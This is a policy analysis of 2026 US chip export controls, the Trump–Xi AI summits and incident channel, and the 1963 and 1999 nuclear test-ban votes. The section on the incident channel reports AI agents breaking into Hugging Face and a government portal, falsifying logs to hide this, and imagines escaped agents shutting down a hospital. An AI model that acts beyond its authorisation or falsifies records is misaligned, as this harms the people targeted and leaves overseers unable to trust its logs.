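A Chinese company that can't import a chip can still rent time on one in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced chips as American controls on China tightened, because data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill by New York Republican Mike Lawler that would give BIS explicit power over such rentals. BIS had supported the bill, apparently assuming it lacked that power, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

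In November it acted without the bill. A rule in force since 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their use changes, and requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies.

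*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes the bureau's own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's lawyers took the phrase as a sign of a split between agencies. The split extends to the cabinet. *Cracks emerge in Trump's Cabinet as Nvidia CEO's return blindsides China hawks* (Gettys), citing the Washington Post, reports that Lutnick has been receptive to Nvidia's case for selling to China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio have been warier.

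The rule is easier to challenge or reverse than a statute would be, so the hawks in Congress still want legislation. BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power, but it now maintains that rentals to Chinese companies have been illegal since 2023. A company could contest that in court, and a later administration could withdraw the rule, just as the current one used it to rescind Biden's unenforced AI Diffusion Rule.

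Negotiators from the two chambers have now approved three of them for the defence bill. The last lawmaker to agree was Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs Senate Banking, on 3 December. This is where each bill stood the next day, on Eastland's account and the House record:

| Bill | What it would do | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers first call on advanced chips | Dropped from the 2025 defence bill |
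| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bar sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months and limit remote access | Agreed for the defence bill, not yet passed |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Agreed for the defence bill, not yet passed |
| MATCH Act | Tighten limits on chipmaking machines and press allies to follow | Agreed for the defence bill, not yet passed |
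| Remote Access Security Act | Give BIS explicit power over rented computing | Passed the House only; the November rule covers much of the same ground |

The Chip Security Act also has backers in both parties. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it, and Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, worked on it in the House with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the three measures are now likely to become law. Trump could veto the package, but Congress overrode him when he vetoed the defence bill in December 2020. He also has little reason to veto it, because he has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, which are a generation ahead of the H200.

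### Does selling chips keep China dependent?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that Chinese companies that build on American chips will keep needing them, and that shutting out American suppliers would let Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, grow and spread Chinese technology abroad. *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026) reports that he repeated the argument in written testimony in December, while accepting that national security must decide which sales are allowed.

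Opponents of the new bills to restrict chip exports cite the 1998 defence bill, in which Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles after reports that American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts, and American manufacturers lost business. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026), by a former congressman who voted for the 1998 measure, argues that the new bills would repeat the mistake. It also cites Huawei's shipments of AI processors in China, which rose from just over 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 in the first half of 2026.

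The hawks reply that the chips help China now, regardless of how they affect its dependence later. "We are arming China by selling these chips," Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican and former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told Fox News. Some of the companies that buy Nvidia's chips agree with him. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). The MATCH Act is the hawks' answer to the argument that Huawei would replace Nvidia, since Huawei can do so only if its manufacturers can get the machines.

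The argument that chip sales would make China dependent on American suppliers assumes that Beijing would accept that dependence if the chips were freely available, but China has been building its own chip industry under both strict and loose American rules. Huawei's growth doesn't settle the question, because it came in months when the H200 was legal but hardly any were arriving. Huang can blame the restrictions, while his critics can blame Beijing's preference for Chinese suppliers. The satellite case is evidence that an export ban can outlast several presidents once Congress writes it into law. Congress did not let the president loosen the 1998 rule until the defence bill for 2013, and even then it kept the ban for China.

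### The November controversy over Nvidia

Nvidia seemed able to fight off the bills again this year. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) described both companies lobbying the White House in September to remove or soften them. Huang resigned on 12 November after reports linked him to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that the Justice Department is investigating for possible chip smuggling. American officials suspect the former executive of ties to Chinese intelligence. Nobody has publicly proved the allegation, Beijing denies it, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang eleven days after he resigned, following lobbying by Trump on his behalf.

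Congress reacted immediately. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told reporters there was "a developing consensus in Congress" on limiting chip exports to China, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid spy scandal*. Mast asked Kessler to appear before his committee on 3 December, and the Senate Banking Committee asked Lutnick to appear on the 10th. Leaders of Foreign Affairs and the Select Committee questioned Huang under oath for nearly twelve hours on 1 December, and he testified publicly to Senate Banking two days later. Scott approved the three bills shortly before opening that hearing.

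The hearings weakened Nvidia's factual case. Huang had dismissed reports of smuggling, but he acknowledged to the senators that computers with restricted Nvidia chips are reaching China illegally, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold to smugglers. The company also announced that it would require some foreign customers to run software that tracks its chips' locations, although its industry group had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible when the Chip Security Act proposed it.

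The controversy sped up the bills, but a majority already supported them. Congress had moved to put all three into the defence bill four months earlier, in July, and Beijing had protested (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The episode mainly removed the lobby that had stopped the GAIN AI Act. It also let Democrats link China to corruption, their midterm theme. Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on Foreign Affairs, wants to know whether national security "was for sale", according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Huang testified that the White House had solicited a donation from Nvidia for Trump's new ballroom, which he called an honour to give. Meeks plans public hearings from January with Lutnick, Rubio and Nvidia's directors. Any president who offered China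 chips as part of a deal would now have to show that nobody had paid for the offer.

### What it costs to look soft on Beijing

Polls only partly support the apparent belief among politicians in Washington that voters would punish them for going easy on China. In a Pew Research Center survey in spring 2025, 77 percent of Americans had an unfavourable view of China, down from 81 percent a year earlier, and the share who called the country an enemy had fallen from 42 percent to 33. In a Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey that summer, 53 percent wanted friendly cooperation and engagement with China, up from 40 percent in 2024. Both surveys predate the H200 decision and the allegations about Nvidia, so opinion may have hardened since. Dislike of China is also a poor guide to how people vote, because someone can dislike the country and still care much more about the price of groceries.

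In 2020 Trump's campaign called his opponent "Beijing Biden", and Joe Biden's advertisements accused Trump of rolling over for the Chinese. Biden won, and in office he kept Trump's tariffs and began the chip controls, which suggests that the attacks influenced his policy more than his voters. In the 2026 midterms, as the Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes observed, promises to beat China did little to help the candidates who made them.

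Trump's own record is the most striking case. In March 2024 the House voted 352 to 65 to ban the video app TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. Trump, who had tried to ban the app in his first term, opposed the bill, campaigned on TikTok and won the election. As president he repeatedly postponed enforcing the law while he arranged a sale. He then approved sales of the H200 chip to China and met Xi three times in 2026. His party lost Congress that year, but the Democrats ran on corruption and the cost of living. The midterms also don't clearly show how voters judged the chip sales, because Mast published the figures two weeks after the vote.

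Trump has suffered more political damage within his own party. Several Republicans in Congress publicly objected when he helped reinstate Huang. *Full List of Republicans Breaking With Trump Over Jensen Huang's Nvidia Return* (Mollman, 2026) includes Senators John Cornyn of Texas and John Curtis of Utah and Representatives Don Bacon of Nebraska and Bill Huizenga. Cornyn and Bacon leave Congress in January, so they have little to fear from him, but Curtis and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, another Republican critic, are staying in the Senate. Trump's officials have fared worse. Head Topics reports that senior White House aides discussed pushing Lutnick out, and both he and Kessler face hearings. Trump kept his ally at Nvidia but is losing control of export policy. Political Wire's *Trump Delivers Setback to China Hawks* (2026) notes that he left that policy tighter than Huang's supporters wanted.

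The clearest backlash against allowing chip exports has come from other politicians, in the form of hearings, hostile amendments and lost allies. This matters more for a halt to AI development than a few points in a poll would, because the same politicians would decide whether to ratify it. A Republican senator who voted for a deal with Beijing would worry about a primary opponent, and the few thousand people who follow chip policy closely include many who fund and write the attacks in such races. The comparison is imperfect because selling an H200 gives China computing power, while a halt would stop Chinese laboratories too. A senator could defend a halt as the strictest control on Chinese AI ever adopted.

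### Chips in a bargain over a halt

Relief from export controls is one of the few things Beijing has asked for that Washington can offer. Chinese delegates raised it in 2024 when Americans wanted to talk about runaway AI. After the November rule, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that stopping the spiral of controls was "very important for China" (*Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, The Straits Times). Lutnick's 2025 deal over magnets shows that an American administration will trade chips for something it wants.

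The trade would make sense even under a halt. The AI systems still in use would need chips, so the United States could sell some to Chinese data centres that accept inspection. Sellers would know where those chips were, unlike smuggled ones. But the AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to anywhere in China for at least 18 months, even to data centres that accept inspection. The president could offer only lesser concessions, such as licences for the H200, in which Beijing has shown limited interest.

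The same laws would make a halt easier to enforce. The Chip Security Act would have exporters monitor the location of their chips or track their inventory, and a halt would require the same for every large stock of chips. The November rule makes data centres abroad find out who owns their customers, and its threshold is low enough to help with a halt. Running continuously at their theoretical top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 750 H100s would take about five months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level at which Sanders and Casar want a pause to apply. Real clusters run well below top speed and would take longer. Officials who enforced the rule would learn to detect computing power on the scale that would matter in a halt.

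However, American controls can't track chips that Americans didn't make. Huawei's 572,000 processors in six months carry no American tracking, and Washington would know about them only through Chinese declarations, inspections and intelligence. The longer tighter controls last, the more reason Chinese companies have to buy from Huawei, so Nvidia's argument is somewhat stronger here than in the debate over trade. China's AI training would be easier to inspect if it ran on Nvidia chips instead of Chinese ones.

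The hawks who built these tools don't necessarily want to use them to enforce a halt. Banks told a Senate hearing in June that no contest mattered more for America's future than beating China in AI, and Scott warned at the same hearing against letting any adversary gain an edge (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). Both want China to have fewer chips so that American companies stay ahead, and a halt would stop those companies as well. Democrats are also unlikely to loosen the controls. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects them to press the administration for stricter enforcement once they run Congress.

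To bargain with chips, a president would have to ask these legislators for an exception. By Putnam's logic, needing their permission could strengthen the president's bargaining position, but only if Beijing believes they would give it. Beijing may doubt that, since the satellite rule took fourteen years to loosen. The ban on Blackwell-class chips could lapse sooner, but if it takes effect around the new year, it will last until at least the middle of 2028, a few months before the next presidential election. Until then, the exception would most naturally go in a bill approving a halt as a congressional-executive agreement, which would need the votes of senators who have spent the past two years closing off such sales.

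## The Trump–Xi summits of 2026

While Congress prepared to take control of chip policy from him, Trump was discussing AI with Xi Jinping. They met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and they are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. So far they have set up a series of talks, promised to warn each other about serious AI incidents, and agreed in general terms that people should stay in control of the technology. These commitments don't limit what either country may build, but they are the closest Trump has come to an AI agreement with Beijing, and he made them without asking Congress for anything.

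### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Shortly before the May meeting, the apparent hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in Washington and elsewhere. During the Beijing visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two "AI superpowers" would start talks on keeping such models away from non-state groups. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead, and he planned to adopt American practices and values first and then "roll those out to the world".

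In September, Bessent was still describing AI as a race, warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won it (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Later that month, he spent the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington negotiating a way for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents. The White House announced the results in a fact sheet late on 25 September (summarised in Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two countries would open a communication channel for incidents, hold a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and both call the technology "super intelligence".

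Both governments announced the incident channel and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They use different names for the talks, which Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). They may also differ over how firm the promise was. By November, Bessent was telling audiences that the two sides had agreed to establish a notification mechanism, but The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that they had agreed only "in principle to explore" one.

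The presidents talked for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for keeping AI under human control. At the White House the next day, Trump told reporters that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not say what the guardrails would contain, when they would be set up or how they would be enforced. Beijing's account of the meeting is broadly consistent with his claim but mentions no agreed guardrails.

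Trump also said that Xi likes the term "super intelligence". Beijing said in September that it valued Washington's use of the term, according to Reuters, but Chinese state media still write "artificial intelligence", even when they report American speeches. Trump called the whole trip a resounding success, including his first three-way meeting with Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin. On nuclear weapons, the three agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce the risks, so nobody has yet agreed to negotiate a limit.

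### What the incident channel needs

One purpose of the channel is to keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. Suppose that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escape from a test at an American laboratory and shut down a hospital in Shanghai. Chinese officials would see an attack coming from the United States and might retaliate. A quick message explaining the accident, with technical details that let Chinese engineers stop the agents, could prevent retaliation. Berkowitz reports that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Neither government has explained which incidents would call for a notice or what a notice would contain.

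Experts interviewed by VOA, the US government-funded broadcaster, suggested several triggers. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group expects one to be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would set a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should hear quickly about an incident that involves nuclear command systems.

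The choice of trigger also matters politically. Triolo's trigger would have applied to American companies more than once this year. In July nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If the targets had been Chinese, his rule would have required the United States to report its own leading company to Beijing, possibly before Congress knew. Chan's rule would produce fewer notices, but a government that waits for serious harm before giving notice has less time to help the other side contain it.

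Either rule depends on what companies tell their own governments. Triolo thinks both countries would have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents before agreeing on a threshold for telling each other. Technical staff would have to run the system, perhaps at the existing AI safety institutes. The US has no such federal reporting requirement. Under the White House accord of September, companies promise to report to their own boards. A duty to report to the government, with penalties for hiding an incident, would most likely need an act of Congress. It would probably be one of the easier AI laws to pass, since it fits Schumer's promise of legislation on serious risks and does not slow any company down.

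Even an honest company may not know in time that its own AI agents carried out an attack. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. The agents had falsified logs to try to hide their activity. If the target were a foreign government, a week would be a long time for it not to know who had attacked it.

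Secrecy will also be a problem. Triolo expects the channel to last only if both sides protect the sensitive information shared through it. A useful notice about an escaped agent has to describe what the agent can do, which American companies and intelligence agencies would prefer to keep from Beijing. The inspections that a halt requires would raise the same conflict more sharply.

### Bessent's dialogue

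The Super Intelligence Dialogue is supposed to settle such details. Bessent leads it for the United States, although he is not a technology official. In The Asia Business Daily's *US Treasury Chief Predicts Oil Price Drop, Slower Inflation as Hostilities End*, he described himself as one of the main officials responsible for AI policy and the overall manager of economic relations with China. Holding both roles gives him more to bargain with than a scientific agency would have, but it also means a tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks.

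He set out the dialogue's purposes on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. According to the Treasury's prepared text, quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the aims were to guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two sides would exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and would set up the direct channel for alerts. He also told the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries.

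Best practices are advice, so exchanging them would not commit either government to testing models or give it a say over the release of the other's models. American companies submit models for pre-release testing voluntarily, so there are few binding American rules that Bessent could share or trade. An exchange could still be useful, because two governments that test for the same dangers would at least agree on what a dangerous model looks like, and any later limit would need such a definition.

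American and Chinese reports of the speech differ slightly. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), Bessent said that the United States "has begun" the dialogue. Shi and Liu (2026) wrote for Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* that the two countries are "currently establishing" it. They included the dialogue's purpose but left out the testing of models, the alert channel and the warning about illusions, perhaps only because a news report on a gala dinner is short.

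The round planned for November does not seem to have taken place as a formal session. VOA reported that officials expected it around the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent said beforehand that the presidents' meeting would advance the dialogue. But coverage of the summit in The Straits Times, KJZZ and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no separate session, delegation or list of topics. Officials may have talked quietly on the sidelines. By contrast, China's Commerce Ministry announced that the new US-China Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November.

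Bessent's own views would make him unlikely to negotiate a halt. After Shenzhen he told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Two days later, on CBS News' *Face the Nation* (*Transcript*, 2026), he blamed a fall in the stock market partly on Democrats who want to slow AI infrastructure construction. If he thinks even a domestic slowdown frightens investors, he has little reason to propose a worldwide one. He could still negotiate a good incident channel, which protects the United States from accidents without requiring its companies to give up their lead.

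### Human control of military decisions

The Shenzhen outcome that sounds most like arms control is a pledge about the use of AI in war. On 20 November Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the same answer he said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He later summarised the agreement as a promise not to launch any major military operation without human involvement.

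These are different promises. Many warships carry guns that can fire at an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. A rule about "any" military decision would appear to ban this automatic firing, while a rule about "major" operations would not. The second rule would also be easy to keep, because generals and political leaders already decide whether to start a major operation. Even the word "involved" is weaker than it sounds, since an officer who approves a computer's list of two hundred targets in a few minutes is involved in the decision but hardly controls it.

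The Chinese account is more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents Bessent's words alongside Xinhua's report that Xi called on both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua's report does not mention weapons or military operations. The two accounts are compatible, since Xi may have agreed to more than Xinhua reported, but anyone trying to hold Beijing to a military pledge would have to rely on an American television interview.

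The statement Joe Biden and Xi made in Peru in November 2024 was narrower and clearer. They affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House and the Chinese Foreign Ministry published that sentence in nearly the same words. It had no inspections behind it, and outsiders could not check whether a country had kept software out of the decision, but a diplomat could quote it to either government. The Shenzhen pledge is less well documented, though it goes much further if it is as broad as Bessent says.

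### What a successor could drop

All the AI outcomes of the three summits are political commitments at most. The Senate has nothing to vote on, and a later president could abandon them without giving notice.

| Outcome | Who announced it | Cost to a successor of dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared term "super intelligence" | White House | None |
| Incident channel | Both governments, in September | Small now, larger once officials use it |
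| Super Intelligence Dialogue | Both governments, under different names | A cancelled meeting and some ill will |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Bessent; Xinhua reported more general words from Xi | Having to defend more autonomous weapons |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump | None until a text exists |

The 2024 US–China talks in Switzerland did not last. Two years later, after a change of president, House Democrats wrote that the two countries had "no reliable means" of informing each other of AI risks. Trump suffered no visible political harm from the lack of a channel.

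The incident channel has the best chance of surviving a change of president, because the people most likely to replace the current administration have also asked for it. It would be safer with staff, a written procedure and a domestic reporting law, since a successor would then have to dismantle an office and ask Congress to repeal a statute. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing similarly told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build enough institutions that the presidents no longer have to intervene in every dispute.

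Congress has a way to find out what the promises are. A 2022 change to the law requires the State Department to send Congress the texts of significant non-binding instruments as well as binding agreements. The chair or senior minority member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee can also make a written request for a particular one. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on House Foreign Affairs, can use this power to ask for whatever the two sides wrote down about the channel, though there would be little text to request if a pledge exists mainly in an interview.

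### Letters and reactions in Congress

On 18 September, before the Washington summit, Meeks, Ami Bera, Sara Jacobs and 26 other House Democrats wrote to Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio to ask for talks with China on AI. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists four aims: shared standards and "red lines" for safety, a standing crisis channel, action against the spread of advanced AI to third parties, and contact between American and Chinese researchers. The signers did not ask for a pause. One of them, Greg Casar, introduced the House bill to ban superintelligence six days later, so at least one supporter of a ban also backed these smaller steps.

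The September summit produced a promise of the crisis channel, and the concern about third parties matches what Bessent had said in Beijing in May. The letter probably had little influence on either, because Bessent was already working on both. But it shows that a Democratic House would have trouble condemning the channel as a concession to Beijing.

On 23 September, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen wrote to Trump seeking a formal agreement with China on how the two countries develop, test and use advanced models, with technical means of checking compliance. They asked him to personally raise the subject with Xi and to consider a mutual pause in development. IANS reported that they cited the arms agreements with the Soviet Union as proof that rivals can negotiate and verify limits. They also said talks with Beijing should not delay safeguards at home. The summit opened the next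 day and produced no testing rules, verification or pause.

Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts signed that letter and also sponsors the Senate bill to restrict chip sales to China. These positions are consistent, because a senator can want China to have fewer chips while there is no agreement and still want both countries to stop if Beijing accepts inspection. Senators like her could be especially useful to a president seeking votes for a halt, since opponents would struggle to portray them as soft on China.

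Republican support for the summit had a different aim. Steve Daines of Montana praised the constructive tone between the presidents and called the relationship "too big to fail", according to IANS. He also said it was very important for the United States to continue to lead in AI. He supports contact with Beijing as a way to keep the competition stable, a position compatible with an incident channel but not with stopping AI development.

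Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, accused Trump of "giving away the store to China" over farm sales and rare-earth minerals. Other Democrats criticised the silence on human rights. None of the senators whom IANS quoted objected to the AI channel. This is mildly encouraging for a modest agreement, though it may only mean that nobody thought the channel important enough to attack. If Trump presents an AI deal and a trade deal together, critics could easily apply Wyden's charge to both.

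### Bargaining without Congress

Supporters of summit diplomacy can point to how fast Trump moved. In September he was reluctant to add any guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, but eight weeks later he was promising joint ones. He needed no committee hearing or vote to do so, and officials who had spent two years promoting the race began to describe cooperation with China as a responsibility. A treaty would also have to start with a president. Leaders who know each other may also be better able to keep other disputes from disrupting the talks. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times that bilateral relations should not be "held hostage by domestic politics", and the Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after Washington announced its new chip rule.

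The objection is that agreement came this quickly because it required so little. Trump can order officials to answer a telephone, exchange testing methods and attend meetings, but promises that would slow AI down need the cooperation of companies, Congress and the next president. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". That offers little assurance for a halt that has to last beyond January 2029, when Trump's term ends.

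The record of 2026 does not prove that Congress was the obstacle. Trump could have published a joint text on human control, agreed on what triggers a notice, or held the November round without a vote in Congress, and he has so far done none of these. Chris McGuire, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations who worked on the National Security Council, offers another explanation. He thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. In Putnam's terms, the two negotiators may have little to agree on at Level I, before domestic approval becomes an issue.

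In Miami, Trump and Xi could agree on a joint text on human control, or on a list of incidents that require a notice, without anyone else's approval. The agenda may leave little room for either, because they also have to settle tariff cuts and decide what to do about a trade truce that expires on 10 January, a week after the new Congress meets.

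## Two nuclear test bans: approved in 1963, rejected in 1999

The promises Trump made to Xi in 2026 needed no vote in Congress, but a treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. The Senate has voted twice on broad bans on nuclear testing. In September 1963 it approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty by 80 votes to 19, and 25 of the 33 Republicans who voted were in favour. In October 1999 it rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, and only four of the 54 Republicans who voted supported it. The country's top military officers had endorsed both treaties, so their support alone can't explain the different outcomes.

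### How Kennedy won over the Joint Chiefs

President Kennedy wanted to ban all nuclear tests. According to *Politics over Promise* (Miller, 1984), he settled for a partial ban because he could not persuade the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the military's most senior officers, to support a full one, and he did not think the Senate would approve it without their support.

The Chiefs worried about cheating because a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on distant instruments, while an explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far from the test site. They therefore opposed a full ban unless it allowed tests too small to identify and gave adequate means of checking for larger ones on Soviet territory. Talks in Moscow in July 1963 stalled on underground monitoring, as earlier talks had for years, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2009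 report *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. The negotiators then left out underground tests and within twelve days agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. That removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains.

The Chiefs still disliked the limited version. Kennedy discussed their opposition in the Oval Office on 9 July, in a taped conversation released by the JFK Library (2007). A week later they sent Defense Secretary Robert McNamara their assessment, published as the State Department's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963). They called such a treaty "militarily disadvantageous". They thought the Soviets probably knew more about very large weapons and could hide some banned tests, such as an occasional small explosion high above a remote part of the southern hemisphere. They also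 doubted that evidence of cheating would often be clear enough to justify leaving the treaty. They concluded that only "overriding nonmilitary considerations" could put it in the national interest.

That conclusion left Kennedy an opening, because weighing nonmilitary considerations was his job. His officials also began preparing for Congress before the text was final. On 21 July the secretaries of state and defense, the director of the CIA and others met to discuss the problems the treaty faced in Congress, and one participant asked for changes to the wording, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963). On 27 July the Chiefs' chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk for help in weighing the treaty's effect on world tensions. Taylor wrote in *Letter from Gen. Taylor to Rusk, July 27* that military considerations were "not the exclusive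 determinants" of the treaty's merits. By 12 August the Chiefs had agreed on a statement that noted their concerns but supported ratification.

They asked for four "safeguards" in return, all of which the United States could carry out alone without breaking the treaty. It would run an aggressive programme of underground tests, maintain modern weapons laboratories that could keep their scientists, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and improve its ability to detect Soviet violations. The safeguards were a *side payment*, a concession that a president makes on another matter, usually defence spending, to win support for an agreement.

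Time magazine reported that Rusk, McNamara, Taylor, CIA director John McCone and Atomic Energy Commission head Glenn Seaborg all testified for the treaty. General Thomas Power, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, told senators in a closed hearing that the treaty was "not in the best interests of the U.S.", according to Time. His dissent did limited damage because the Chiefs, who outranked him, had endorsed a statement supporting the treaty.

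Kennedy also sought public support for the treaty. He went on television the day after the negotiators finished and encouraged a citizens' committee organised by the magazine editor Norman Cousins. By September, about four in five Americans supported the treaty in polls.

Senators wanted the Chiefs' conditions in writing. Mike Mansfield, the Democratic majority leader, and Everett Dirksen, the Republican minority leader, went to see Kennedy, who sent them a letter on 10 September with "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" on the safeguards and several other points. The letter persuaded Dirksen, and the Congressional Research Service credits him with winning over the Senate. Dirksen was an *endorser*, an expert or legislator with inside information whose support reassures other senators that a deal is safe. The Senate voted two weeks after the letter, following almost three weeks of floor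 debate.

The safeguards were a serious setback for anyone who hoped to end the arms race. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, all of them underground. In 1971 a Pentagon official credited the underground programme with making two new missile systems far more effective. But one safeguard, the promise to stay ready for atmospheric tests, did not last. President Ford relaxed it in 1976, and Congress barred spending on it in 1993. The treaty remains in force.

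### Two years of delay and twelve days of debate

In September 1996, Bill Clinton became the first leader to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. It prohibits every nuclear explosion, however small, with no end date. To detect violations, it provides for 321 monitoring stations around the world and on-site inspections of suspicious events. Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate a year later.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty stalled in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The committee's chairman, Jesse Helms of North Carolina, refused to take it up until the committee had voted on changes to a missile-defence treaty and on the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, neither of which Clinton had submitted to the Senate. The deadlock lasted almost two years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*. Daryl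 Kimball, who led a coalition of groups that supported the treaty, wrote in the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* that many people on both sides put off preparing during this period for a debate they did not expect. Clinton named nobody to build support in the Senate, and his impeachment trial and the war over Kosovo took up the first half of 1999.

That summer all 45 Democratic senators demanded hearings, and in September Byron Dorgan of North Dakota threatened to hold up other Senate business until he got a debate. They did not know that Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, and James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, were already privately lobbying uncommitted senators. By 14 September Kyl had persuaded 34 senators to vote no, enough to block the treaty, and by the end of the month he had 42.

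Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, then offered the Democrats the vote they had asked for. Under an agreement of 1 October, the Senate would bypass the committee and vote as early as 12 October, after 18 hours of debate. Each party's leader could offer one amendment. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, by comparison, had 23 days of committee hearings and nine days on the floor. The Democrats accepted partly because they expected no other chance until mid-2001 and hoped Republicans would hesitate to vote against a treaty that at least 70 percent of the public favoured.

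Clinton therefore could not ask the doubters what they needed and then promise it, as Kennedy had done with Dirksen. The Democrats used their one amendment to write six safeguards into the text of the Senate's approval. Five updated the 1963 list. The sixth said the president would be prepared to leave the treaty if the government could no longer certify an important type of weapon without testing it. Clinton had set out all six in 1995, but nobody had time to bargain over them with sceptical senators.

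### What the experts told the Senate

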